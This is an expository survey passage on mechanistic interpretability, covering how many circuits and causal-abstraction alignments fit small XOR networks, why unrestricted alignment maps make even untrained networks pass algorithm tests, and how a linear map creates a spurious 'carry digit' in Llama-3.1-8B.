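In the three-unit network, infinitely many directions pass the test for a single variable, even with the algorithm and the layer fixed. Méloux and colleagues left the algorithm and the layer open as well. They trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that they could list every candidate explanation and count how many met the field's usual criteria.

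### Two orders of search

Interpretability researchers tend to search in one of two orders, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In the first, they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did with the IOI circuit. In the second, they start with an algorithm and look for the sites that hold its variables, as users of DAS do.

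The circuit-first search applies two tests. The first, *circuit error*, measures how far a circuit's predictions are from the full network's, so a perfect XOR circuit gives the network's answer on all four inputs. The second test applies to an interpretation of the circuit, in which the analyst decides which of each unit's numerical outputs count as 0 and which as 1, and assigns the unit a logic gate such as AND or OR. The interpretation is a *consistent mapping* if, on every input, each unit's 0 or 1 is what its gate would produce from the 0s and 1s that enter it.

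The algorithm-first search uses patching. A mapping aligns the algorithm's intermediate variables with groups of units. It is *perfect* if its IIA is 100%, and *minimal* if dropping any unit would lower its IIA. Without the second condition, an analyst could create more perfect mappings just by adding units that have no effect.

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It has 18 connections, which gives 262,144 possible subsets of connections to keep. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. For the algorithm-first search, they tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, so at least one of the two algorithms fits the network in 80 or more ways.

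### Two readings of the same units

An even smaller XOR network shows how two readings can conflict. It has two hidden units:

A = tanh(x₁ + x₂)

B = tanh(2 − x₁ − x₂)

The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off just below 1. The output is A + B − 1.24, which counts as True if it is above zero. To read the units as logic gates, we have to choose a cut-off above which an activation counts as 1.

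| Input [x₁, x₂] | A | B | Output | A, B with cut-off 0.5 | A, B with cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0.96 | −0.28 (False) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| [1, 0] | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.28 (True) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| [0, 1] | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.28 (True) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| [1, 1] | 0.96 | 0 | −0.28 (False) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Gates | | | | A is OR, B is NAND, output is A AND B | A is AND, B is NOR, output is A NOR B |

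Both readings are consistent on all four inputs, but A detects that at least one input is 1 with the lower cut-off and that both are 1 with the higher cut-off.

Patching distinguishes the OR and AND readings of A. With [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source, copying A makes the output 0.96 + 0.76 − 1.24 = 0.48, which is True. If A is OR, the patch leaves its value at 1, so the output should stay True, as it does. If A is AND, the patch changes its value from 0 to 1, so the output should have become False. Over the 32 possible tests (16 pairs of inputs, two units), the OR reading is right every time and the AND reading is right 12 times, for an IIA of 37.5%.

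Suppose we keep the cut-off at 0.5 but call the low values 1 and the high values 0. A becomes NOR, B becomes AND, and the output is A NOR B. This is the same algorithm as in the last column with the two units exchanged, and it passes all 32 tests. So the reading in the last column had a workable algorithm but assigned its variables to the wrong units.

The example suggests two reasons for caution about the figure of 535.8. First, consistency on ordinary inputs is a weak requirement, and some of the explanations might fail if someone patched the units. Second, some explanations differ only in notation. For example, swapping the names of 0 and 1 gives a new set of gates but exactly the same predictions. Sun and Toneva make a similar argument about circuits in general. Unless a circuit has to be minimal, an analyst can always produce another faithful one by changing the basis of a variable or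 adding a variable that does nothing.

The first caution doesn't apply to the 159 mappings, because they have passed every patching test. They are the stronger evidence that the usual criteria don't single out one explanation, although Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique to be useful.

### Wider networks and harder tasks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median count of candidate explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Some of this growth occurs simply because a wider network has far more subsets to try. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping.

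Training one network on more Boolean functions at once, up to four, had the opposite effect and lowered the counts, plausibly because a network with more to compute has fewer spare units to form alternatives. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* follows up on these results by varying how small networks are built and trained. Methods that push a network to use fewer connections, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, correlated only weakly with the uniqueness of explanations. Width again increased the number of equivalent circuits, and task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway while their circuits became more redundant.

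Given that last finding, a circuit count like 85 is an upper bound on the number of mechanisms, and possibly a very loose one. A network can have a single route from input to output and still have many perfect circuits, because adding any set of harmless parts to that route produces another perfect circuit.

### What it means to run a circuit alone

Circuit error is measured by running the circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted. Deleting a unit is the same as setting its contribution to zero, a value the unit may never take in normal use.

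Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a clear case of this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The neurons hold nearly the same values whatever the question, and the model's preference for the right answer depends on them. These neurons would therefore appear essential in a test that deletes units but irrelevant in one that patches them.

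A second assumption is that if a circuit works without the rest of the network, the rest can be left out of the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a tiny model like the one Wang and colleagues imagined. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B. The four possible circuits are A alone, B alone, both, or neither. The first three have zero error, so circuit error can't distinguish them.

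Intervening on single units can distinguish the candidate circuits. If X is 0 and an experimenter sets A to 1, the real model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B ignores A and wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. More generally, if at least one candidate predicts every output correctly, adding interventions can only shrink the set of perfect candidates.

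This is encouraging for intervention tests, but the only explanation that passes them here is the entire network. An explanation that has to predict the effect of every intervention on every unit can leave out only the parts that never affect the output. An analyst who wants a circuit smaller than the network has to decide which interventions the circuit may get wrong.

### Why the smallest circuit doesn't settle it

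Choosing the simplest explanation from the list does not single out one circuit in the two-copy model, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. No measure of simplicity that treats A and B alike can break the tie, since exchanging them leaves the model unchanged. Choosing the simplest would also exclude the circuit with both units, which is the only one that predicts the interventions correctly.

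"Smallest" also has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* and illustrate them with a toy circuit that combines the outputs of six nodes by XOR. The nodes compute v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0. Everything except v₁ cancels, so the full circuit returns x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
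|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one node breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

The common greedy method, which deletes one part at a time for as long as the circuit still works, guarantees only the weaker kinds of minimality. If it continues until no single part can be removed, it may stop at v₁, v₂ and v₃, although v₂ and v₃ could both be removed at once. More than one circuit can also be subset-minimal. The pair v₂ and v₄ is subset-minimal here, but so are three other pairs, and none of the four includes v₁.

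The smallest circuit, v₁ alone, is unique in this example, but it does not reliably predict how the network responds to interventions. It implies that v₂ is irrelevant, yet flipping v₂ alone in the full network always flips the output, because v₃ no longer cancels v₂'s effect.

Ties also occur in trained networks. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, a post in the 2026 series *Which Circuit is it?*, examines an XOR network with two hidden layers of two units each. Several choices of units give perfect circuits, and each choice works with several sets of connections. The post shows two circuits with the same accuracy and number of connections but different wiring.

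### Ranking the circuits that remain

The researchers then tried to rank these circuits with increasingly demanding tests. The two leading candidates were 34 and 44, numbered after the sets of units they contain. The researchers first compared them with the full network on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). Neither test clearly separated the two. When they trained the network without noise, the leading candidates were 44 and 47. Circuit 44 did better on noisy inputs, while 47 did better on inputs far outside the training range.

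*Poking and Editing the Circuits* changed a unit that the circuit and the full network share and checked whether the two outputs changed alike. With values in the normal range, circuit 34 followed the network slightly more closely than circuit 44 did. Extreme values did not distinguish the circuits, probably because tanh levels off and every circuit ends up in the same flat region. The paper also changed units outside the circuit, which should have had little effect if the circuit were the whole explanation. Normal values had little effect, but with extreme values no circuit's output still matched the network's. We would expect this from the two-copy model, since units left out of a circuit can still influence the output.

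The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the whole circuit as one component and everything else as its surroundings. The researchers took a clean input and a corrupted one and copied states between the two runs, which gave four scores:

- *Sufficiency* is high if copying the circuit's clean state into the corrupted run restores the answer.
- *Necessity* is high if copying its corrupted state into the clean run destroys the answer.
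- *Completeness* is high if the clean state of the surroundings cannot restore the answer in the corrupted run.
- *Independence* is high if the corrupted state of the surroundings does not destroy the answer in the clean run.

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only Circuit 34 had the top scores for completeness and independence. So the most useful evidence came from patching the part of the network outside the explanation, and researchers who test only their proposed circuit would miss that evidence.

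This settled which units belong to the circuit but not how they are connected. Versions of circuit 34 with different connections all had the same four scores, even when neither version was a subset of the other. This is probably because the patches replace the states of units, so the scores depend on which units the circuit includes and not on which connections it keeps. The researchers suspect that methods based on activations may be unable to resolve this, and they plan to examine the weights instead. A smaller change might be to patch single connections, as some circuit-discovery algorithms already do in language models.

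### From toy networks to language models

XOR has only four inputs, so a candidate circuit needs to get only four answers right. A language model handles far more inputs, which should rule out many candidates, but it also has far more parts from which to build them. There is now some evidence about which effect is stronger.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two structures that have perfect accuracy on the IOI task but share only 4.1% of the parts in either. Both also meet the standard quality criteria. Non-uniqueness of the kind seen in XOR networks therefore also appears in a task that researchers have studied for years.

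Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) whether such differences in structure reflect differences in computation. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task in which the model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They found the circuits with an algorithm called ACDC, which replaces the value sent along one connection with the value from a corrupted input and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. In the largest model, this left about 2.6% of some 80,000 connections.

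Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times each on words from four frequency bands and on a mixed control set, which gave 75 circuits. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the differences between their circuits don't necessarily mean the model has separate mechanisms for them. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within a single band also gave different circuits. They conclude that the algorithm samples from a set of interchangeable circuits, and that small differences in the data determine which redundant connections it keeps.

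A control experiment makes this more convincing. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different components. The same procedure found a difference in function there, so it can detect separate mechanisms. But the results depend heavily on how the circuits are evaluated. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only those ACDC chose, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

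These circuits are mostly compatible in the sense used earlier, since they share a core and differ in dispensable parts. That may not hold in general. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices an analyst makes when looking for a circuit, and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The two results don't contradict each other, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied mainly the inputs and kept one discovery algorithm. Together, the results suggest that changing the data mostly changes which redundant parts appear, while changing the method can change what the circuit computes.

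Yavuz applied the exhaustive counting of the XOR studies to language models by restricting it to 12 neurons at a time, which have 4,096 subsets. The models answered two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The correct answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases across three models with one to two billion parameters, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one. Replacing the values of randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

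The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Such separate subsets were much more common when the model had only weakly preferred the right answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the logit difference was below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that threshold after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is tentative, but the pattern makes sense because a model close to changing its answer needs only a small push, which many different sets of neurons can supply.

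## Untrained networks that pass the test for an algorithm

Most alignment maps are rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every network passes the test for every algorithm if the map is unrestricted. They also trained maps that gave language models with random weights a perfect score on this test for the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

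### Three kinds of alignment map

The map determines which coordinates a patch can change separately, so choosing a kind of map means assuming something about how the network stores information. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map.

| Map | What it does to the state before the patch | Assumption about encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing, so the patch copies individual neurons | Each variable has its own neurons |
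| Linear | Rotates it, as in DAS | Each variable has its own flat subspace, which may cut across neurons |
| Non-linear | Bends and stretches it in a reversible way | A variable may be stored along curves or other complicated shapes |

Their non-linear maps were *reversible residual networks*. Such a network splits the state into two halves and alternately adds a function of one half to the other. The functions can be very complicated, because subtracting them restores the original state. With more or wider layers, the map can be more non-linear.

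### Why an unrestricted map always works

The theorem applies to ordinary patching, which copies only values that the network can produce from real inputs or earlier patches. It has five conditions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
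3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that clearly produces it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third condition can fail in language models, though it seems to hold in practice.

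The AND network with the 20-degree rotation, which outputs True if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8, is small enough to illustrate the proof. Suppose we want it to pass the test for an algorithm it has no apparent reason to contain. The algorithm has one variable, V, which records whether the two inputs match. It outputs True if x₁ is 1 and the inputs match, which is a correct but roundabout way to compute AND.

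With [1, 0] as the base and [0, 0] as the source, the algorithm keeps x₁ = 1 from the base, takes "match" from the source, and outputs True, although each input alone gives False. No rotation can make the network output True here. Its output on the base is −0.52, and patching along any single direction raises it by at most 0.07. Patching both coordinates copies the source, which gives False.

An unrestricted map has no such difficulty. We number the four inputs and give each one's hidden state a code that repeats its number:

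- [0, 0] becomes (1, 1)
- [1, 0] becomes (2, 2)
- [0, 1] becomes (3, 3)
- [1, 1] becomes (4, 4)

We then align V with the first coordinate. Patching from [0, 0] into [1, 0] changes the code (2, 2) to (1, 2). No input has this code, so we are free to decide which hidden state it stands for, and we choose one that makes the network output True, such as (5, 1). Mapping back gives that state, and the output is 5 + 1 − 1.8 = 4.2. We can do the same for every other pair:

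| Base | Source [0, 0] | Source [1, 0] | Source [0, 1] | Source [1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | (0, 0), False | (−1, 0), False | (−2, 0), False | (−3, 0), False |
| [1, 0] | (5, 1), True | (0.94, 0.34), False | (−4, 0), False | (5, 2), True |
| [0, 1] | (−5, 0), False | (−6, 0), False | (−0.34, 0.94), False | (−7, 0), False |
| [1, 1] | (5, 3), True | (−8, 0), False | (−9, 0), False | (0.60, 1.28), True |

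The map swaps each of these 16 states with its code and leaves every other point of the plane where it is, so it is invertible. All 16 tests agree with the algorithm, for an IIA of 100%.

The patched code identifies both the source and the base, and our choice of states is a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only its last step, which maps some states to True and others to False. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough spare states because a whole region of states produces each output. The patched codes form a list, and a region contains more points than any list can.

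The fifth condition matters here only on the table's diagonal, where the base and source are the same input and the patch changes nothing. Everywhere else, our choices determine the result. So if the base and source nearly always differ, as they do in experiments that draw them at random, a network that can't do the task could still score close to 100%.

### Equality judgements with and without training

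The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues reused the equality task from the original DAS experiments, with two pairs of objects and a three-layer network. Each object was a list of four random numbers. The researchers scored every map on new inputs.

They tested three algorithms. The first computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. The second has a variable only for whether the left pair is equal. The third copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step.

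For the two algorithms with equality variables, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer, as in the original experiments, but non-linear maps scored close to 100% in all three layers. Even if the network has merged the two comparisons by the third layer, that layer still has a different state for each input, so a flexible enough map can separate the comparisons again. The apparent location of the variables therefore depends on the map.

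With the most complex map, the first layer of an untrained network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm that compares both pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too.

No one knows independently which algorithm the network uses in either case. Sutter and colleagues dealt with this by using a similar task with three pairs of objects. If a, b and c record whether each pair is equal, the correct answer is "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is logically the same as "b and (a or c)". They trained one network to hold the first formula's intermediate values in its second layer, and another to hold the second formula's. They then tested each network for both algorithms.

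With linear maps, each network scored about 100% for the algorithm it was trained to use. The first network scored about 75% for the other algorithm, and the second about 65%. With non-linear maps, these differences almost disappeared. This is strong evidence against relying on flexible maps, because the right algorithm for each network was known and could be identified with linear maps.

For the algorithm that copies the first object, however, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues first checked whether the network had lost the necessary information. They ran 1,280,000 random inputs through it, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same state.

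More likely, the map was too small. It couldn't exceed 55% even on its own 1,280,000 training examples, but it fitted over 99% of the examples when trained on only 1,000. Recovering the first object is also difficult because the map must separate many states that the network places very close together. In the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest states that disagreed on at least one.

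### Language models before training

For IOI, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving something away was named first or second. Patching in its value from a sentence with the opposite order should switch the answer to the other name. They patched half of the mapped coordinates in the middle layer and trained each map on a million patches.

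Only the two larger models learned the task, but models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% with random weights and a non-linear map. Non-linear maps could also align the algorithm with the two smaller models after training, although training lowered those models' IIA. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models' states become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

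The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map did nearly as well but dipped at step 1,000, perhaps because the model was then predicting mainly from word frequencies and ignoring the context. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. So as the model learned the task, simpler maps became enough to score close to 100%.

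A failure to find an alignment isn't very informative either. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more training runs of the largest model, and in one, even a complex map didn't work, although the model had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough. The maps were hard to train, and some had low scores for a long time before suddenly improving.

### Limiting which maps to accept

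Researchers could accept only maps that expose information in a form later layers can use. A neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of the state, so it can read a linear direction in one step, but decoding a curved arrangement would usually take more computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report that neuroscientists give a similar reason for using linear maps between brain activity and models. Sun and Toneva define a representation more strictly, allowing only linear maps that do not lengthen any vector, so that a map cannot amplify a faint signal.

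A linear rule would exclude the lookup table for the AND network, but it could also exclude real mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, so no flat subspace holds the position separately. It is less clear whether large language models do anything similar. Some arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as evidence of non-linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues classify it as a linear feature with more than one dimension, and they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

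The rule also assumes part of what researchers want to find out, because an experiment that allows only linear maps can't show that networks store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues found it intuitive that linear maps are the right choice for IOI, because the maps' scores rose with the model's ability, but they could not give a formal argument for this. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may learn part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues later found spurious alignments with linear maps in tasks including two-digit addition.

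### Testing on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it has a separate entry for each pair of inputs and no rule for a new one. That suggests testing each map on inputs it hasn't seen. The IOI experiments already tested on new sentences, but the names in them had appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely new names, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model. In the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well. Presumably the trained model represents the order of the names similarly whatever the names are, while in the untrained model the map has to learn each name separately.

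This is the paper's clearest separation between trained and untrained networks, but it may not hold for other tasks. In the equality task, the objects were random numbers, so almost every test input was new, and the untrained network still scored above 80%. The map itself had probably learned to compare the objects, and a map that computes the variable will generalize well whatever the network does.

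The result also depends on which inputs are missing from the test. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are each 0 or 1 and always equal. A hidden unit copies X₁, the output copies the hidden unit, and X₂ has no effect. Suppose also that in a simple algorithm, an input variable determines a middle variable, which determines the output. We can align the algorithm's input with X₂, its middle variable with the hidden unit, and its output with the model's output.

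This account passes every test on the two permitted inputs. For example, if the inputs are both 0 and we set the hidden unit to 1, the output becomes 1 in both the model and the algorithm. But the account wrongly implies that X₂ causes the output. If the inputs were X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, it would predict 0, while the model would return 1. Limiting the complexity of the map would not exclude this account, because the alignment uses individual units.

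One could defend the account by adding the condition that X₁ equals X₂. Every explanation needs some condition of this kind, because for any finite set of inputs, some other network behaves identically on that set and differently elsewhere. The condition makes the account's predictions correct, but the account is still wrong about the cause. An experimenter who can change X₂ while keeping X₁ fixed will discover the mistake immediately. In a language model, it is much harder to know which features of the test sentences always occur together.

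### Charging for complexity

Researchers could penalize complex maps instead of forbidding them. Researchers who study probes faced the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a variable that the network never uses. Some measured how much a probe could memorize. Others reported accuracy and complexity together, or counted the information needed to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues note that these researchers never agreed on an answer, and they see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity for alignment maps either.

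*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes measuring an explanation by its total description length, which is the length needed to describe the model as a set of connected parts plus the length needed to interpret those parts. The first length depends only on the model. The paper calls the second subjective because it depends on the interpreter's frame of reference, so two researchers could assign different lengths to the same map.

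Comparing networks avoids some of this difficulty. If the same linear map scores far higher on a trained model than on an untrained copy, then training has made the variable easier to access, however complex we consider a linear map to be. This is also why researchers report a random-network baseline. Such a gap doesn't establish that the model uses the variable in ordinary operation, but it does show that the map alone doesn't account for the trained model's score.

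### Which translations count as implementation

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that if a physical system implemented a computation whenever some mapping connected their states, almost anything would implement almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also respect the system's parts and the causal relations between them.

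Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is a stronger version of the old objection, because causal abstraction already includes requirements like Chalmers's. In their definition, a *translation* re-describes the network with a new set of variables without losing any information, and the network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the translated network. The definition depends on which translations are permitted, such as all linear ones. If every translation is permitted, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm.

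They accept this consequence. On their view, causal explanations identify what would change an outcome and how someone could control it, and an alignment does this however complicated the translation is. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm. (They also describe the necessary maps as strikingly difficult to learn, but in the experiments this was true mainly of the algorithm that copies the first object.)

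Geiger and colleagues deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to predict what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after more training, and for tasks that nobody has defined precisely, rather than explain one network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs. Geiger and colleagues expect an algorithm to help with this only if its variables correspond to something native to how the system works. They think the right class of translations may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

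One of their examples is difficult for several of the proposed rules. Two circuits each take two pairs of bits and output 1 if both pairs match or neither does. In the first circuit, B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. In the second circuit, D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four bits. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect.

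The second circuit doesn't appear to use the stepwise method, but we can translate its variables by setting B₁ equal to D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 when D₁ equals D₂. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so D₁ and D₂ are both 1, and only the second pair matches in the source, so D₁ and D₂ are both 0. Copying D₁ alone from the source into the base doesn't change the output. Copying B₁ instead makes B₁ 0 and leaves B₂ at 1. Translating back sets D₂ to 0, so the output becomes 0, as the stepwise algorithm predicts.

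This works for every pair of inputs, so testing on more inputs would not reveal a problem. The translation needs only one logic gate, so a complexity penalty would be small. Requiring the translation to be linear would exclude it, because a linear patch makes the same change to D₂ whenever the base and source differ in the same way, and here the same difference sometimes requires raising D₂ and sometimes lowering it. As with the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, D₁ distinguishes the inputs without affecting the output, and the translation uses it to control D₂.

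A difference between the two circuits could appear when they learn a new task. Suppose each has to learn to report whether the second pair matches. The first circuit already has the answer in B₂ and only needs to connect it to the output. The second has no single variable with that answer, so it needs another gate to combine D₁ and D₂ or to compare the bits again. Someone who believed the second circuit used the stepwise method would underestimate what it still had to learn.

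## The carry digit in two-digit addition

An unrestricted map can align almost any network with any algorithm, and linear maps can mislead too. The carry digit in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, is an example. Rotations fail to find the digit. A slightly more flexible linear map appears to find it, but the researchers who trained that map argue that the model doesn't use what the map found as a carry.

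### The hypothesis and the first results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, including methods that locate variables in language models. For sums of two numbers with up to two digits each, they hypothesize that the model uses the method taught in school, in which it adds the ones digits, sets a carry to 1 if the result is above 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits.

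Suppose the base input is 27 + 64, which has a carry and equals 91, and the source input is 18 + 11, which has no carry and equals 29. Patching in the source's carry should leave the ones digit at 1 and lower the tens digit from 9 to 8, so the model should answer 81. A patch that copied the source's answer would give 29.

Other pairs in the benchmark make it easier for a method to pass for the wrong reason. The sums 17 + 75 and 11 + 71 have the same tens digits, and their answers, 92 and 82, have the same last digit. Patching the second sum's carry into the first should give 82, but so would copying the tens digit of the second answer. DAS seemed to find the carry on pairs like this, in Llama's middle layers at the last token, but it failed completely on randomly chosen pairs. Mueller and colleagues concluded that DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead.

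The benchmark's scores average over the different kinds of pairs. These are the IIA percentages for Llama at the best layer, for the carry and three other variables:

| Variable | Whole state | Selected neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry digit | 45 | 58 | 55 | 65 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 68 | 73 | 65 | 91 |
| Continent of a city | 62 | 80 | 72 | 83 |
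| Country of a city | 53 | 59 | 57 | 64 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a state as a longer list of features, most of them zero. DAS did best on all four variables, unsurprisingly, since it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. Its score for the carry is about the same as its score for a city's country, although Mueller and colleagues found some evidence for the country variable and only faint signs of the carry. The difference becomes clear only when the random pairs are scored separately.

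In Gemma-2, a smaller model that reads each digit as a separate token, DAS reached 35% for the carry, which is no better than chance. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a later competition on the same benchmark. A variant of DAS with a non-linear training step raised the best score for the country from 64% to 79%, but the best score for the carry stayed at 65%. To explain the poor results, Mueller and colleagues had suggested that the models may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly.

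### Reading one direction and writing to another

In *Parasite Features*, Llama solved 99.1% of the sums, and a rotation again failed to locate the carry. Sutter and colleagues then tried a slightly more flexible map that was still linear. It rotates the state and then stretches the plane formed by the first two coordinates, and the patch replaces one coordinate of the stretched plane. This map passed the carry test with high accuracy in several layers and did best in layer 20.

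The stretch matters because DAS measures the difference between two states and adds it back along the same direction, while a general linear map can use two directions:

new state = base state + [r · (source state − base state)] w

The patch reads along r and writes along w. The only restriction is that r · w = 1, so the angle between r and w can be large and w can be long.

A state with two coordinates, d and s, shows what this allows. Suppose d is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one, but has no effect on the answer. Suppose s is 0 for every sum, but pushing it below −5 lowers the answer by ten and pushing it above 5 raises the answer by ten. The base, 27 + 64, is at (1, 0), and the source, 18 + 11, is at (−1, 0). The patch then works as follows:

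1. The map replaces s with s − 4d, which turns the base into (1, −4) and the source into (−1, 4).
2. The patch copies the first coordinate from source to base, which gives (−1, −4).
3. Undoing the map adds 4d back to the second coordinate, which gives (−1, −8).

Since s is now below −5, the answer falls from 91 to 81. Here r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 4). A rotation can't produce this effect, because even the best one, which mixes the two axes equally as in the three-unit network, moves s by only 1.

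Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always do this under three conditions:

- **Steering.** There is a direction along which a large enough push one way gives one output, and a large enough push the other way gives the other output.
- **Separation.** There is a direction that divides the inputs into the two classes, such as sums with and without a carry.
- **Tight classes.** The differences within each class are small enough that the map can amplify the difference between classes past the steering threshold without also pushing members of the same class across it.

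In the example, suppose d varies by up to 0.1 around 1 or −1, and s by up to 0.5 around 0. The map multiplied d by 4, but any factor between about 3.1 and 22.5 would have worked. The conditions don't require the model itself to connect d with s. When a map links two causally unrelated directions in this way, Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*.

A version of the result also holds for rotations. A rotation can't increase distances, so the classes must already lie far apart along the separating direction. In the example, d would have to be above 5.5 for one class and below −5.5 for the other.

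### What the map found in layer 20

To see which case applied in Llama, Sutter and colleagues tested points across the plane that the map had learned. For each point, they took a random test sum, moved its state there, and recorded how much the answer changed.

Sums with a carry and sums without one formed two clusters along one diagonal. Both clusters lay in a region where the answer didn't change. Along the other diagonal, the answer rose by ten on one side of this region and fell by ten on the other.

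A sum can move from the carry cluster to the no-carry cluster and keep its answer. If this plane held the carry the model was using, that move should have lowered the answer by ten. Patching both coordinates of the plane, instead of just the one the map selected, should therefore do almost nothing, because it would place the base among the sums in the source's class. The one-coordinate patch succeeds only because it sends the state to a part of the plane where no sums lie.

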